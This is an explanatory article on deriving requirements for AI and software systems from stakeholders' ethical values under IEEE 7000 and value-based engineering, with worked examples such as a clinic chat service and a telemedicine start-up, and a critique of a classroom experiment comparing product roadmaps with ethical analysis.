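# Deriving requirements for AI systems from stakeholders' ethical values, context of use and risk analysis

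## Values, requirements and the steps between them

Requirements engineering is the part of software and systems engineering in which people work out, write down and check what a system has to do. A requirement is a statement such as "the app sends the patient a reminder the day before an appointment". Most requirements, like this one, start from a function. Since the 1990s researchers have also tried to start from what people consider good or worth protecting, such as privacy, health or fairness, and to derive requirements that engineers can build to and testers can check. The most explicit instructions for this are in IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body. It applies to software-based systems in general, including AI systems.

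### Kinds of requirement

The *Foundation Level Handbook* (Glinz, van Loenhoud and colleagues, 2022), the companion text to a professional certificate, lists three senses in which people in the field use "requirement": a need that someone perceives, a capability or property that a system must have, and the written record of either. Distinguishing these senses is useful when working with values. For example, a patient may need to keep a diagnosis from an employer, the system may have to encrypt messages, and the document may contain only one line about "data security", from which no reader could work out the patient's worry.

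Glinz and colleagues sort requirements by the concern behind them. A functional requirement concerns a result or behaviour that the system provides. A quality requirement concerns how well the system provides it, such as how quickly, reliably or securely. A constraint limits the possible solutions beyond what the functional and quality requirements make necessary, as when a law requires a clinic to keep its data in one country. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) groups quality requirements and constraints under the older label "non-functional".

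Glinz and colleagues warn that it is often misleading to define functional requirements as what a system does and quality requirements as how it does it, though this shortcut is popular. A requirement that an entry form have fields of 32 characters in a 12-point font is functional, even though it includes details of "how". A physicist who needs software for a particle detector, if asked what it should do, will probably answer that it must handle the large volume of data, which is a quality requirement.

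Ethical values make requirements harder to sort, because one value tends to lead to all three kinds. Respect for privacy may require a function (the service asks before it stores a conversation), a quality (a layperson understands the question) and a constraint (no conversation leaves the clinic's own servers). A team that classifies ethical values as "non-functional" will overlook the functions it has to add.

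### Stakeholders, values, context and elicitation

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a system or whom the system affects. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) divides stakeholders into direct ones, who interact with the system, and indirect ones, who rarely or never interact with it but are still affected. Suppose a clinic wants an AI chat service that answers patients' medical questions. The patients and the nurses who read the chats are direct stakeholders. A patient's sister is an indirect stakeholder if her hereditary illness comes up in a chat.

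"Value" is the term most likely to cause confusion, since requirements engineers already use it in an economic sense. Glinz and colleagues define the value of a requirement as its benefit minus the cost of eliciting, validating, documenting and managing it. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning instead define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, such as morning tea or a walk in the woods. The 2017 survey narrows the focus to ethics and morality.

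Value-based engineering, the method that Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues in Vienna built around IEEE 7000, instead follows the philosopher Max Scheler, for whom people, objects and activities can all bear values (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022, *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*). On this account, people sense values through feeling and may sense them only in part. Interviews are then a starting point, and someone has to fill the gaps, whereas interviews could in principle yield the whole list if values are simply what people consider important.

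The context of use is the people, places, institutions, data flows and time span in which a system will operate. For the clinic's chat service, it includes the waiting room where a neighbour can read the screen, the company that hosts the AI model, and the years for which the clinic keeps its records. Elicitation is the work of finding out from people and documents what the system should do and respect. In Glinz's glossary, it can include creating requirements as well as capturing them. This is realistic, because few patients arrive with a settled view on how long a chatbot should keep what they tell it.

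### The chain in one example

In value-based engineering, a team follows a fixed series of steps from context to finished design. It first describes the setting and identifies the people the system will affect. Then it asks them, using questions drawn from moral philosophy, how the system could benefit or harm them, and collects the values behind their answers.

From the values that recur and carry special weight, the team identifies core values, which are those central to this system in this context. Spiekermann and Winkler use the term "value qualities" for the concrete ways in which a core value is upheld or harmed ("value demonstrators" in the standard). For example, the clinic's patients might say that nobody should sell their chats or record them in secret, which are both qualities of privacy. They might never mention informed consent, so the team also consults law and philosophical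 literature to complete the set. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values with their qualities to set the priorities for development.

The team next turns each pair of core value and value quality into one or more ethical value requirements. For privacy and informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that users must be able to consent easily, based on information that is instantly accessible and comprehensible to laypeople. This requirement is more definite than "informed consent" but still leaves the design open. A good requirement also gives testers something to measure. Management, rather than the programmers, may have to meet an ethical value requirement. For example, the organisation must decide how open it wants to be about what happens to the data before anyone can write an honest, readable consent text.

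The next step is to identify threats. A threat is anything that could leave an ethical value requirement unmet, and a control is a system requirement or organisational measure that counters it. Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe a real threat to informed consent from early research on web browsers. Friedman and colleagues divided informed consent online into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then assessed successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999 against these criteria. Over that period, users became able to see more of the cookies (small files through which a website recognises a returning visitor) and gained more ways to refuse them. Yet in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without notifying the user, as it had in 1995, and neither browser gave users information about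 the potential harms or benefits of a given cookie.

While redesigning the Mozilla browser to better support informed consent, the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, based on its evaluations. People who face too many consent requests stop paying attention to them and accept or decline automatically. A consent screen can therefore satisfy every rule about wording and still fail to obtain informed consent.

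The team keeps all of this in a value register, a numbered record that links each core value to everything derived from it. An entry for the clinic's chat service could look like this:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value 1 | Privacy |
| Value quality 1.2 | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement 1.2.1 | Before the service stores a conversation, the patient can agree or refuse, with information that is at hand at once and that a layperson understands |
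| Threat A | The text uses legal language that patients cannot follow |
| Control A | The clinic tries the consent screen on patients without legal or technical training and rewrites it until they can explain it back |
| Threat B | Patients see so many requests that they agree without reading |
| Control B | The service asks once, at the moment when it is about to store something |

The developers finally build an ordinary consent screen. Its wording, timing and pre-release trial all trace back to privacy. If a manager later proposes dropping the trial, the team can use the register to see which value this would harm. The team also keeps using the register after launch. If an expected quality fails to appear in practice, or an unexpected one does, they can start another round from that point.

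In the example, no improvement to the screen will protect the patient's sister, because she never sees it. The team either writes a further requirement for people whom patients mention, such as having the service remove their names before storage, or records a residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. For systems that are especially risky, or where values such as health or security are at stake, a fuller impact assessment comes before the choice of controls.

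### From value sensitive design to a standard

The browser project was an early trial of value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the mid-1990s. The approach combines conceptual, technical and empirical studies. In the conceptual study, the researchers worked out what informed consent means. In the technical study, they inspected the browsers and rebuilt one, and in the empirical study they watched how people fared with the result. The three kinds of study inform one another. For example, the evaluations led the researchers to add a criterion to their original concept of informed consent.

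In 2017 Friedman, Hendry and Borning described fourteen methods for such work. They expect designers to adapt the methods, treat using them as a skill that people learn, and take "progress, not perfection" as a motto. Spiekermann and Winkler credit the approach with more than 200 case studies but complain that it never produced a strict process that companies could follow consistently. They have an interest in saying so because they offer such a process themselves, but the description is fair. The looseness looks deliberate, since designers who can choose and alter methods can fit them to an unusual case, though this leaves outsiders without a trail to audit.

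Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, combined value sensitive design with risk assessment and participatory design (designing together with future users) in a 2016 textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*, which became the starting point for IEEE 7000. IEEE approved the project in June 2016, with Ali Hessami as chair of the working group and Spiekermann as vice-chair. According to her 2021 account in Technology and Society, the group decided early on that the standard should not focus mainly on better AI or ethical algorithms, because that would have narrowed its mission. The group wanted to close the gap between the managers who plan innovations and the engineers who build them, so that ethical and functional requirements would be in the same product plan.

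Spiekermann wrote the first draft of the standard in the summer of 2017. Case studies tested the 2018 version, and the group then answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots. The IEEE standards board approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021, after a vote in which 77 experts took part and 93 per cent accepted the text. In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the same text as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), number 24748-7000, using a fast-track procedure for standards that a partner body has already finished.

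Nobody has revised it since. In March 2026, IEEE still listed the 2021 edition as active, with no current project in its working group. In August 2026, the British standards body listed the 2022 ISO/IEC/IEEE edition as current. IEEE reviews its standards at least every ten years, so this one is due for review by 2031.

### What the standard prescribes and what it leaves open

IEEE 7000 requires a project to carry out and document four main processes: exploring the system's context and planned operation, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, and basing the design on risk. A fifth process, transparency management, runs alongside them and governs what the project shares and with whom. The standard specifies the purpose, outcomes, tasks, inputs and outputs of each process, and defines roles for the project team. The most distinctive role is the Value Lead, who knows enough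 ethics and engineering to guide the others. Spiekermann and Winkler stress that managers, developers and product owners share responsibility for the project's ethics, and that the Value Lead does not own it.

The standard is less strict about the organisation itself than its promoters suggest. Spiekermann and Winkler present five conditions that a company must meet, including openness to a wide group of stakeholders and top management's dedication to ethical values. The published document lists the same five items in an introduction that is formally not part of the standard, and describes them as policies that make the standard easier to apply.

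The project team, its stakeholders and the organisation's leaders decide which values count. The standard lists typical ethical values in an annex, but only for information. Its processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical", and using them cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the outcome depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who apply them. An auditor could use the register to confirm that a company asked, ranked, decided and followed through, but this would not show whether it decided well. A company could complete every process and still build something that many people would condemn.

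The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, and it leaves the details of health, safety and security to existing standards. Its use is voluntary, and following it does not establish compliance with any law.

The most important limit for AI is that the processes work best when the context of use is known. ISO/IEC/IEEE recommend them mainly to organisations that build for a known setting, or at least for known typical uses. Their examples include a care robot for a nursing home and an AI chat system that gives medical advice, teaches a language or recommends music. The processes are less usable for a generic camera system or a computer chip that could end up in anything. The developer of a general-purpose AI model starts closer to the chip maker's position than to the care robot maker's, because customers decide later what to do with the model.

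## What is missed when requirements start from technical functions

Even companies that know their setting well tend to plan products from functions. They usually do this with a product roadmap, which charts the features a product should have over the coming years and the technology each one needs. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, cite an industry survey in which 89 per cent of product managers listed maintaining the roadmap among their activities, making it the most common one. The managers spent an average of 12 hours a month planning and communicating it. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a similar habit across requirements engineering, which has traditionally paid little attention to stakeholders' values and emotions. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) adds that questioning many stakeholders takes time and money that projects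 may lack, and that ethics often has low priority.

### Where each approach starts and stops

A team drawing up a roadmap forecasts which technologies will matter, considers how competitors might use them, and compares both with what it can build itself. It then chooses where to invest, and those investments largely determine the features. The team considers customers' needs because the company is building for its customers, but it considers other people's interests less systematically. Bednar and Spiekermann expect a privacy or security problem to reach the roadmap once customers raise it or it becomes a public issue, but they think problems that the media have not discussed are unlikely to get there.

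In value-based engineering, a team also starts with a rough idea of the product, but then asks how wide use of it would affect people. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) requires the team to work on this question with representatives of direct and indirect stakeholders, including critics of the system. It also requires the company to consider not building the product.

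| | Function-led specification | Value-led specification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Technical capabilities, the market and competitors | A rough idea of the product and the setting it will enter |
| People consulted | Mainly customers, managers and industry experts | Direct and indirect stakeholders, including critics |
| What counts as a defect | A feature is missing or does not work as specified | The same, and also any harm to a prioritised value, even if every feature works |
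| When the work is done | When the planned features pass their tests | When the requirements meet their thresholds, with monitoring for as long as the system runs |

The last row exaggerates the difference somewhat. Function-led work doesn't end either, because companies constantly update their roadmaps. But a roadmap item is finished once the feature works, whereas a requirement such as "patients understand what they are agreeing to" can fail years later even if the software hasn't changed, for example because the clinic has begun to treat people who speak another language.

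### How a working system can wrong people

One of the products Bednar and Spiekermann studied was an app modelled on Foodora, a company whose couriers delivered restaurant meals by bicycle. Customers and restaurants took to Foodora's service quickly and enthusiastically, but the company later drew criticism for its tough policies and low hourly wages. An app of this kind manages couriers' tasks, contracts and payments, and it can work without errors while their wages stay low, so fixing bugs would not have helped them.

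Spiekermann and Winkler describe a telemedicine start-up in which patients talk to a general practitioner by video, and the practitioner refers them to a specialist whom other doctors have rated highly. The business plan already named 12 values, including efficiency, convenience and better health, and it provided for security and privacy. Even if the video link is stable and the database always returns a well-rated specialist nearby, uninsured patients may find that the specialist will not treat them. A practitioner who can see a patient's insurance status may take less care. Young doctors who have no reputation yet will not appear in the ratings, and doctors who rate one another may become competitive or dishonest. Stakeholder representatives identified 214 possible negative effects in all. These were predictions, not observed harms, but most of the effects described here would not show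 up as faults in any test of the functions.

The start-up's problem was partly an incomplete list of functions, since engineers can often express an ethical concern as a functional requirement once they have thought of it. An example is "The practitioner's screen does not show the patient's insurance status." But a method that starts from functions has no step at which someone would look for such a requirement. Other concerns never become functions. For example, the start-up's managers would themselves have to find specialists who will treat poor patients at an affordable price.

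### The roadmap experiment

To test how much an explicit search for values adds to a roadmap, Spiekermann and Bednar, then her doctoral student, studied 71 master's students in information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. In the winter semester of 2017, 12 students worked on the bike courier app and 24 on a fictitious smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. A year later, 35 students worked in 18 teams on a telemedicine service, which the start-up's chief executive presented to them in person. The analysis therefore covers 36 individuals and 18 teams, or 54 units in total.

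The students first attended about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a roadmap for their product. Some weeks later, after another six hours of lectures on three ethical theories, they analysed the same product again. They listed benefits and harms for stakeholders (utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences), then effects on people's character (virtue ethics), and finally personal principles that the product might undermine or should foster (deontology, the ethics of duty). For each idea, they named the underlying value and proposed a product characteristic that would protect or foster it.

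This produced more than 2,000 ideas. Coders labelled each one and recorded whether it described a positive, negative or neutral effect. For the first two products, two coders worked independently and reached a kappa of 0.65 to 0.69 on the full set, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They then settled their differences by discussion. Coders counted an idea as a value idea if it named or implied a value, so encryption in a roadmap counted as security. If a student had the same idea in both tasks, the researchers credited it only to the roadmap, so the right-hand column of the table below shows only what the ethical analysis added.

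| Mean per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Value ideas | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Classes of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Originality score | 0.30 | 0.60 |

None of the 54 roadmaps mentioned an adverse effect. In the ethical analysis, students wrote about couriers' exhaustion and sense of powerlessness, and about a child whose creativity suffers from constant play with a digital toy. On average, a roadmap idea about a product was shared by 70 per cent of participants, compared with 40 per cent for an idea in the ethical analysis. The originality score is one minus this average share, so the roadmaps scored 0.30.

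The kinds of value also differed. Technical values such as ease of use and IT security made up 61.9 per cent of the value ideas in the roadmaps and 4.7 per cent of those in the ethical analysis. Values that concern individuals, such as free time or control, rose from 18.9 to 51.0 per cent, and social values such as community and human contact from 2.4 to 10.5 per cent. The share of economic values hardly changed (15.1 against 13.7 per cent), so the students still considered business in the ethical analysis.

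Both methods almost entirely missed the environment. The roadmaps contained no environmental values, and in the ethical analysis they made up 1.1 per cent of value ideas. The only one Bednar and Spiekermann report is a greener city in which bicycles replace motor vehicles for deliveries. The students could have thought of electronic waste from smart toys or emissions from the AI functions they had planned. Bednar and Spiekermann could not tell whether their instructions or the choice of theories caused the gap. All three questions direct attention to people, which may partly explain it. If so, a value-led method also misses some values, and which ones depends on the questions the team asks.

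### Problems with the comparison

The students always did the roadmap first, and they attended a second course of lectures before starting the ethical analysis. They then went over the product three more times. These passes yielded 9.3, 5.9 and 2.5 new value ideas, an average of 5.9 per pass, barely more than the 5.4 from the single roadmap. The average slightly understates the later passes, because repeated ideas did not count. But some of the increase must come from extra time and practice, and the experiment cannot show how much. A control group that revised its roadmap three times would have helped to estimate this.

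Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the lack of randomisation and urge caution about their significance tests. To compensate, they credited overlapping ideas to the roadmap. This makes the result for the number of value ideas conservative. With repeats included, the ethical analysis produced 1,264 value ideas and the roadmaps 291, or about 23 against 5 per student or team. But removing repeats does not remove the effect of practice, which appears in new ideas. Removing them also probably inflates the originality score of the ethical analysis, because common ideas such as security often appeared in the roadmap first and the remaining ideas were more likely to be rare.

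*Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (2026) compares elicitation with and without AI support, using a design meant to reduce the learning effects that arise when people repeat a task. Every condition used the same scenario and required a document with the same structure. A comparison of roadmaps with ethical analysis could use the same design, with separate groups and equal time.

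A more serious problem is that only the ethical analysis asked for harms, so students would be expected to list more of them there. According to *Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023), the roadmap task told students to list and prioritise the product's core characteristics over five years, match them with technical capabilities, and consider competitors. The first part of the ethical analysis told them to "identify benefits and harms associated with the widespread use" of the product.

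Unlike the other students, the telemedicine teams had to list direct and indirect stakeholders before they began the roadmap. Their roadmaps mentioned 3.9 stakeholder groups on average, compared with 1.4 for the courier app and 1.6 for the teddy bear. The extra instruction may have more than doubled the number, although the product, the teamwork and the online form were different too. The teams' ethical analysis still added another 4.7 stakeholder groups. Their roadmaps also recorded no adverse effects, so listing the people affected was apparently not enough to make the students consider what might happen to them.

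The count of zero also depends on how the coders classified ideas. IT security was the most common value idea in the roadmaps. A student who plans for encryption presumably has a data breach in mind, but the coders recorded such plans as a positive value or a neutral feature, so the roadmaps may contain some awareness of harm that the count does not include.

Students stood in for both stakeholders and product managers. No one took part as a courier, parent or patient, and real product managers would know more about the industry. The students earned credits for the tasks and later sat an exam on both methods, which gave them a reason to fill in every part of the ethical template. The researchers counted ideas without rating how useful or likely they were, so a list of ten adverse effects may include some far-fetched ones.

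Finding harms did not necessarily change whether the students would recommend investing in the product. Bednar found that, when asked after each analysis, they remained optimistic and largely ignored the critical arguments they had just written down. Bednar and Spiekermann's 2022 study of what each ethical theory contributes used the same sample, so it does not independently confirm any of these results.

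### Why "ten times more" does not follow

Spiekermann and Winkler made the much stronger claim in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) that value-based engineering leads to "ten times more value harm detection" than ordinary development. Their preprint cites a 2021 working paper by Bednar and Spiekermann, which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment.

The published data cannot support the claim that the ethical analysis finds ten times as many harms as the roadmaps. Students listed an average of 10.0 adverse effects in the ethical analysis and none in the roadmaps, so the difference is ten but the ratio is undefined. Across all 54 units, the ethical analysis yielded 541 adverse effects. If one student had written one harm into one roadmap, the ratio would have been 541 to 1, and if every roadmap had contained one, it would have been about ten to one. A ratio that depends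 so heavily on a few remarks is very weak evidence about either method.

The comparison with ordinary development is also too broad. The experiment compared ethical analysis with a classroom roadmap, whereas companies may also carry out security tests, legal reviews and user trials, any of which can uncover harms. The data do support the more modest conclusion that students wrote down no harms when they planned features without being asked about them, but many when they were asked specific questions about harms, character and principles. That is reason enough for a company whose planning consists mostly of a roadmap to add such questions. The experiment did not test whether the company would need three ethical theories to do so, or whether asking "who could this hurt, and how?" would work nearly as well.

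### Combining the two sets

The same results give a reason to keep the roadmap. Counting repeats, the roadmaps contained about 180 technical value ideas and the ethical analyses about 60, even though the ethical analyses had more than four times as many value ideas overall. The students may have felt they had already dealt with maintenance and ease of use, but a team working from the ethical list alone would have had little guidance on either.

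Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) see a similar neglect in debates about AI. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, they argue that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that proposals for "ethical" or value-aligned systems often skip the question of whether a system works or benefits anyone. They consider functionality a necessary first step in protecting people from harm. If the telemedicine service sends kidney patients to the wrong specialist, it harms them no matter how fairly it treats the uninsured.

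Spiekermann and Winkler agree that the ethical analysis cannot produce a complete design. They require a team to combine the functional requirements with the controls from the ethical work in one "holistic system design concept". The team must then build prototypes from it and check them against the thresholds set for the ethical value requirements. In the telemedicine case, the combined design would include a stable video link and a searchable database, as well as a screen without insurance details and agreements with specialists who accept uninsured patients.

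Bednar and Spiekermann propose a lighter version called value-based roadmapping. The team sketches a roadmap, reviews it with the ethical questions, revises it, and ideally repeats the cycle. Not every value has to end up in the product. This is a sensible use of their findings, because the experiment also tested the ethical analysis as an addition to the roadmap.

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) combine the two sets more formally in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. They write human values as goals and align them with the system's functional goals and its goals for adapting to changing conditions. They then turn these goals into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements that software can check for conflicts, so clashes between human values and the system's other goals can be found before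 it is built. They showed that this was feasible for a medical network of body-worn sensors.

AI projects have a further difficulty, because much of the system's behaviour comes from training data rather than from written requirements that developers then code. Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, reviewed 126 studies and note that data scientists now often specify the high-level requirements, which can lead to systems in which data quality takes priority over stakeholders' needs. A team that wants to combine the two sets of requirements therefore has to involve the data scientists before they choose the data.

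Spiekermann and Winkler warn that when a value is vital to stakeholders, existing or external components that engineers developed without this kind of risk analysis are difficult to fit in, and the company may have to rebuild the system from scratch.

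## Describing the context of use and finding the people affected

A company can avoid some of this rebuilding if it finds out early which outside components its product will depend on and whom the product will affect. In value-based engineering, a team does this work before it asks anyone about values. It writes a concept of operations, draws the system's boundary, lists the stakeholders and traces the data. In practice the steps overlap, since tracing the data may well reveal a supplier the team had forgotten.

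### The concept of operations

A concept of operations outlines, in words or diagrams, what an organisation intends a system to do and how it assumes the system will work. Engineers wrote such documents long before IEEE 7000. NASA's template, the *Concept of Operations Annotated Outline*, opens with the project's background and the system's context, and lets the exact content vary with the project's type, size and complexity. Spiekermann and Winkler expect at least a rough sketch of the system's main parts, stakeholders, data flows, connected systems and setting.

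For the telemedicine start-up, a few sentences would be enough to describe the video call, the referral to a specialist, and the prescriptions and sick notes that the practitioner can write. A feature list would include the sick note only as a form to fill in, but an account of who does what would also show that it gives patients a reason to call. One stakeholder representative wondered whether patients would lie over video to get one. A useful concept of operations therefore covers policies and people's incentives as well as software.

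The usability standard ISO/IEC 25063 already has a format for describing a context of use. Spiekermann and Winkler find it helpful but too narrow, because it covers how users' characteristics affect a system but not how the system might change its users. They want the team to visit the setting if it can, and otherwise to imagine it with the product in wide use, because some harms appear only at that scale. If a handful of patients use the ratings database, a young doctor without ratings loses very little, but if most patients in the region find doctors through it, that doctor may struggle to attract patients. In *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, Spiekermann (2023) mentions research at her institute suggesting that people think more carefully about a system's effects when they imagine it as a future monopoly.

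### Suppliers inside the boundary

The start-up planned to use video software from one outside company and store health data with another. Because patients would see a single service, they would blame the start-up if someone hacked the storage company, however well the start-up had secured its own software. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore want the ethical analysis to include at least every direct supplier and any other supplier whose conduct could matter ethically, especially those that handle personal data.

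Spiekermann gives the example of a web shop that sells intimate toys. The owner may guard customers' data carefully and still expose those customers if the card company that handles the payments reuses the purchase records. She cites a 2017 report by the Viennese activist Wolfie Christl, who found that Visa had provided data on 14 billion purchases to the data broker Oracle.

A company does not gain influence over a supplier by including it in the analysis. Spiekermann and Winkler borrow a classification from the system life cycle standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 that sorts combinations of systems by how tightly they are managed. In the tightest kind, "directed", one organisation builds and manages the whole, and the parts normally serve its purpose. In an "acknowledged" combination, the suppliers stay independent but recognise shared objectives and name people responsible for them. In both cases,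 the company should check that it can access the parts of the suppliers' systems it relies on. Customers have little say in how ordinary cloud storage runs, so the start-up had to look for an unusually open provider. With a budget for five people, it might also have had no control over how the video company handled data.

A company that buys an AI service may not know what it is buying. Spiekermann saw a university try to automate the reading of thousands of applicants' motivation letters. The project sent a year's letters to an outside text-analysis service, which returned a motivation score and a personality profile for each applicant. The project lead, who was still a student, knew almost nothing about how the service produced these results, and found out only that its training data came from Twitter. Nobody had planned to check whether the scores were valid for application letters, and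 as far as Spiekermann knows, the university dropped the idea. She suspects the scores were noise, though she reports no test of them. Whether or not she is right, the university could not have explained a low score to a rejected applicant.

In such a case, Spiekermann says the organisation should either negotiate a say in the algorithm, the training data and later changes to the service, or decline to use it. Her general rule is not to use any outside service that the organisation cannot access or control. Few small companies could follow this rule strictly, and Spiekermann and Winkler concede that suppliers often refuse access. A company can still test a closed service on its own cases and record what it cannot inspect as a residual risk. At the university, admissions staff could have scored a sample of letters themselves and compared their scores with the service's.

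### Who counts and who speaks for them

The draft of IEEE 7000 that Spiekermann and Winkler quote includes as stakeholders those who only perceive themselves to be affected, so a company cannot exclude critics by arguing that their fears are unfounded. Indirect stakeholders can also include future generations, animals and sacred places, which others have to represent.

The telemedicine project named 20 stakeholders. The direct ones included students who might want sick leave on exam days, uninsured foreigners who do not speak the national language, and elderly people without internet access. The last group is not strictly direct, because its members cannot use the service. Listing them matters more than how they are classified, since a company that studies only its users will miss them. The indirect stakeholders included young doctors without a reputation and the medical profession as a whole.

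A team cannot invite everyone affected, so it works with representatives. Besides critics, Spiekermann and Winkler ask for members of the target market and people who will raise the concerns of minorities, such as staff of non-governmental organisations. If the company sells abroad, it should add representatives from each region. *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) describes how two voice assistants responded in 2017 to a user who said "I am so sad". In the United States, Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. The assistant of the Russian company Yandex replied that nobody had said life was a fun event. A team that consulted people from only one of these countries might not notice that it was choosing between comforting users and being tough with them.

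Spiekermann and Winkler select representatives using the systems theorist Werner Ulrich's questions about the sources of participants' motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. For the telemedicine service, a highly rated specialist would be a doubtful choice to represent all doctors, because that specialist gains patients from the ratings. The chief executive has the power to decide, and the practitioners have medical knowledge. An uninsured patient may have neither power nor expertise, but she has a legitimate claim to a say because the service could turn her away. A charity that speaks for her needs some basis for doing so, such as regular work with uninsured patients.

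People may also attend a meeting but say little, as a nurse might in front of the head of her clinic. Spiekermann and Winkler take their standard for a fair hearing from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described an "ideal speech situation" in which everyone can take part equally, question any claim, and freely express attitudes, wishes and needs. No company meeting will fully achieve this, because the company sends the invitations, may pay the participants and makes the final decision, but the ideal can help a team spot what is wrong with a particular meeting. If the nurses fall silent whenever their manager speaks, the team can talk to them separately. If patients cannot follow a technical claim, someone has to explain it before they can question it.

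Companies often prefer not to invite critics. According to Spiekermann, many organisations fear that critical voices will limit their freedom to choose, and she takes this fear as a sign that they may have something to hide. Other people are missing because taking part takes time, and Spiekermann and Winkler expect that companies may have to pay them. In the telemedicine case, patients were missing and students stood in for them. A student who imagines being uninsured may miss what an uninsured patient would notice at once.

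### What people expect to happen to their data

The description of data flows follows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as "contextual integrity". On this view, passing on information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient who tells a practitioner about a kidney problem expects a kidney specialist to hear of it, but would object if an employer did. Keeping the information secret from everyone would not help the patient, so the team has to ask who may receive which information, and on what terms.

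Spiekermann and Winkler recommend listing the parts of the system that process data, including those of relevant suppliers, along with the flows between them, the people whom the data describe, the types of data and any expectations attached to them. They apply this to two types of data in the telemedicine service:

| | Health information | Ratings of specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the data describe | Patients | Specialists |
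| Who supplies them | Patients and the doctors who treat them | Doctors who recommend colleagues |
| What these people may expect | Consent, confidentiality, no commercial interest | The same, at least from the specialists' point of view |
| Where the company may differ | It may be tempted to sell diagnosis data | It may want to exploit the ratings commercially |

The bottom row shows two conflicts before anyone has held a workshop on values. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore use the description to collect a first set of ethical issues. But the expectations in the table are the analysts' own suggestions. Patients might accept some commercial use, or object to something else, such as a practitioner taking the call in an open-plan office. Until someone asks the patients, the team should mark these expectations as assumptions.

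### The robot that tells the truth

Context can change what a requirement should be, as well as how important it is. Spiekermann and Winkler imagine a humanoid household robot whose developers programmed it to always tell the truth. The household is hiding a political dissident who rightly opposes an oppressive regime. When the police ask where the dissident is, the robot tells them.

This example adapts an old objection to Kant's strict ban on lying. It needs no data, because one convincing counterexample refutes a rule that is supposed to hold everywhere. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that developers need to understand the political surroundings, the time span and the available infrastructure, which descriptions of context in computing usually omit. The robot would learn from commonly used context factors, such as the user's location and the people nearby, that a police officer is at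 the door, but it would learn nothing about the government that sent the officer.

A developer can avoid building a robot that has to judge governments by having it decline to tell visitors anything about who is in the house. The robot would then never lie, and the dissident would have a better chance of staying hidden. Instead of "answers truthfully", the requirement would be something like "does not lie to members of the household, and does not disclose information about them or their guests to others without permission". This would also shield a violent husband from police who are looking for his wife, so the team would have to decide on exceptions for emergencies, and a sensible exception in one country could be dangerous in another. The developer at least knows that the robot will work in a home, which is more than the developer of a general-purpose AI model can assume.

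### What students found in the shop

Spiekermann's second example comes from an exercise at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Students analysed an indoor location-tracking system meant to help older customers shop for clothes. One group first read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the system's most important ethical challenge. Another group received no list, visited the shop and talked to older customers. These students concluded that the most important value the system could offer was help, such as finding a sales assistant quickly, getting around the shop more easily and saving time. They also learned that the customers cared less about privacy if they got real help in return for their location data.

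The two answers lead to different products. A team that starts from privacy would probably focus on consent, deletion and limits on tracking. A team that starts from help might add a large green button for summoning staff, as Spiekermann suggests, and the shop would have to employ enough staff to respond.

Spiekermann argues from this that lists steer teams away from what matters in a particular setting, and that teams should begin without them. The exercise is very weak evidence for that. One group read a list and the other visited the shop, so the visit alone could explain the result. Using four groups, one for each combination of list or no list and visit or no visit, would have separated the two influences. Spiekermann also does not report the size of the groups, how the students were divided, or how she compared their answers. The answers may not conflict, because privacy was named as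 a challenge and help as a benefit, and the same system can have both.

The customers' views are also a limited guide to design. People looking for a sales assistant will naturally value help, but they may not have considered that a record of the aisles they visit could reveal their income or health. Value-based engineering checks for this after the visit. The team uses lists only at this stage, when it compares its priorities with the law and international agreements. In the 2021 account, this check ensures that privacy ends up ranking above help. In the 2022 account, Spiekermann and Winkler say more cautiously that privacy might rank above help, or at least high enough for the system to comply.

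Spiekermann recalls a similar case, in which a military project used the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI and struggled to find any privacy or well-being issues, because a pilot in a battle is not concerned with them. She blames the list, but the list included a relevant value, well-being. The team seems to have applied it to too few people, since the pilot is only the direct stakeholder and the well-being of people on the ground is plainly at stake too.

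### Watching the context after release

A team can foresee only some of the ways people will use its product. The robot's owner may move abroad, or the government may change while the robot is still in use. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend recording the context of use again after deployment and monitoring indirect stakeholders as well as users. A doctor who loses patients because of the ratings has no account with the service and will not appear in its user surveys.

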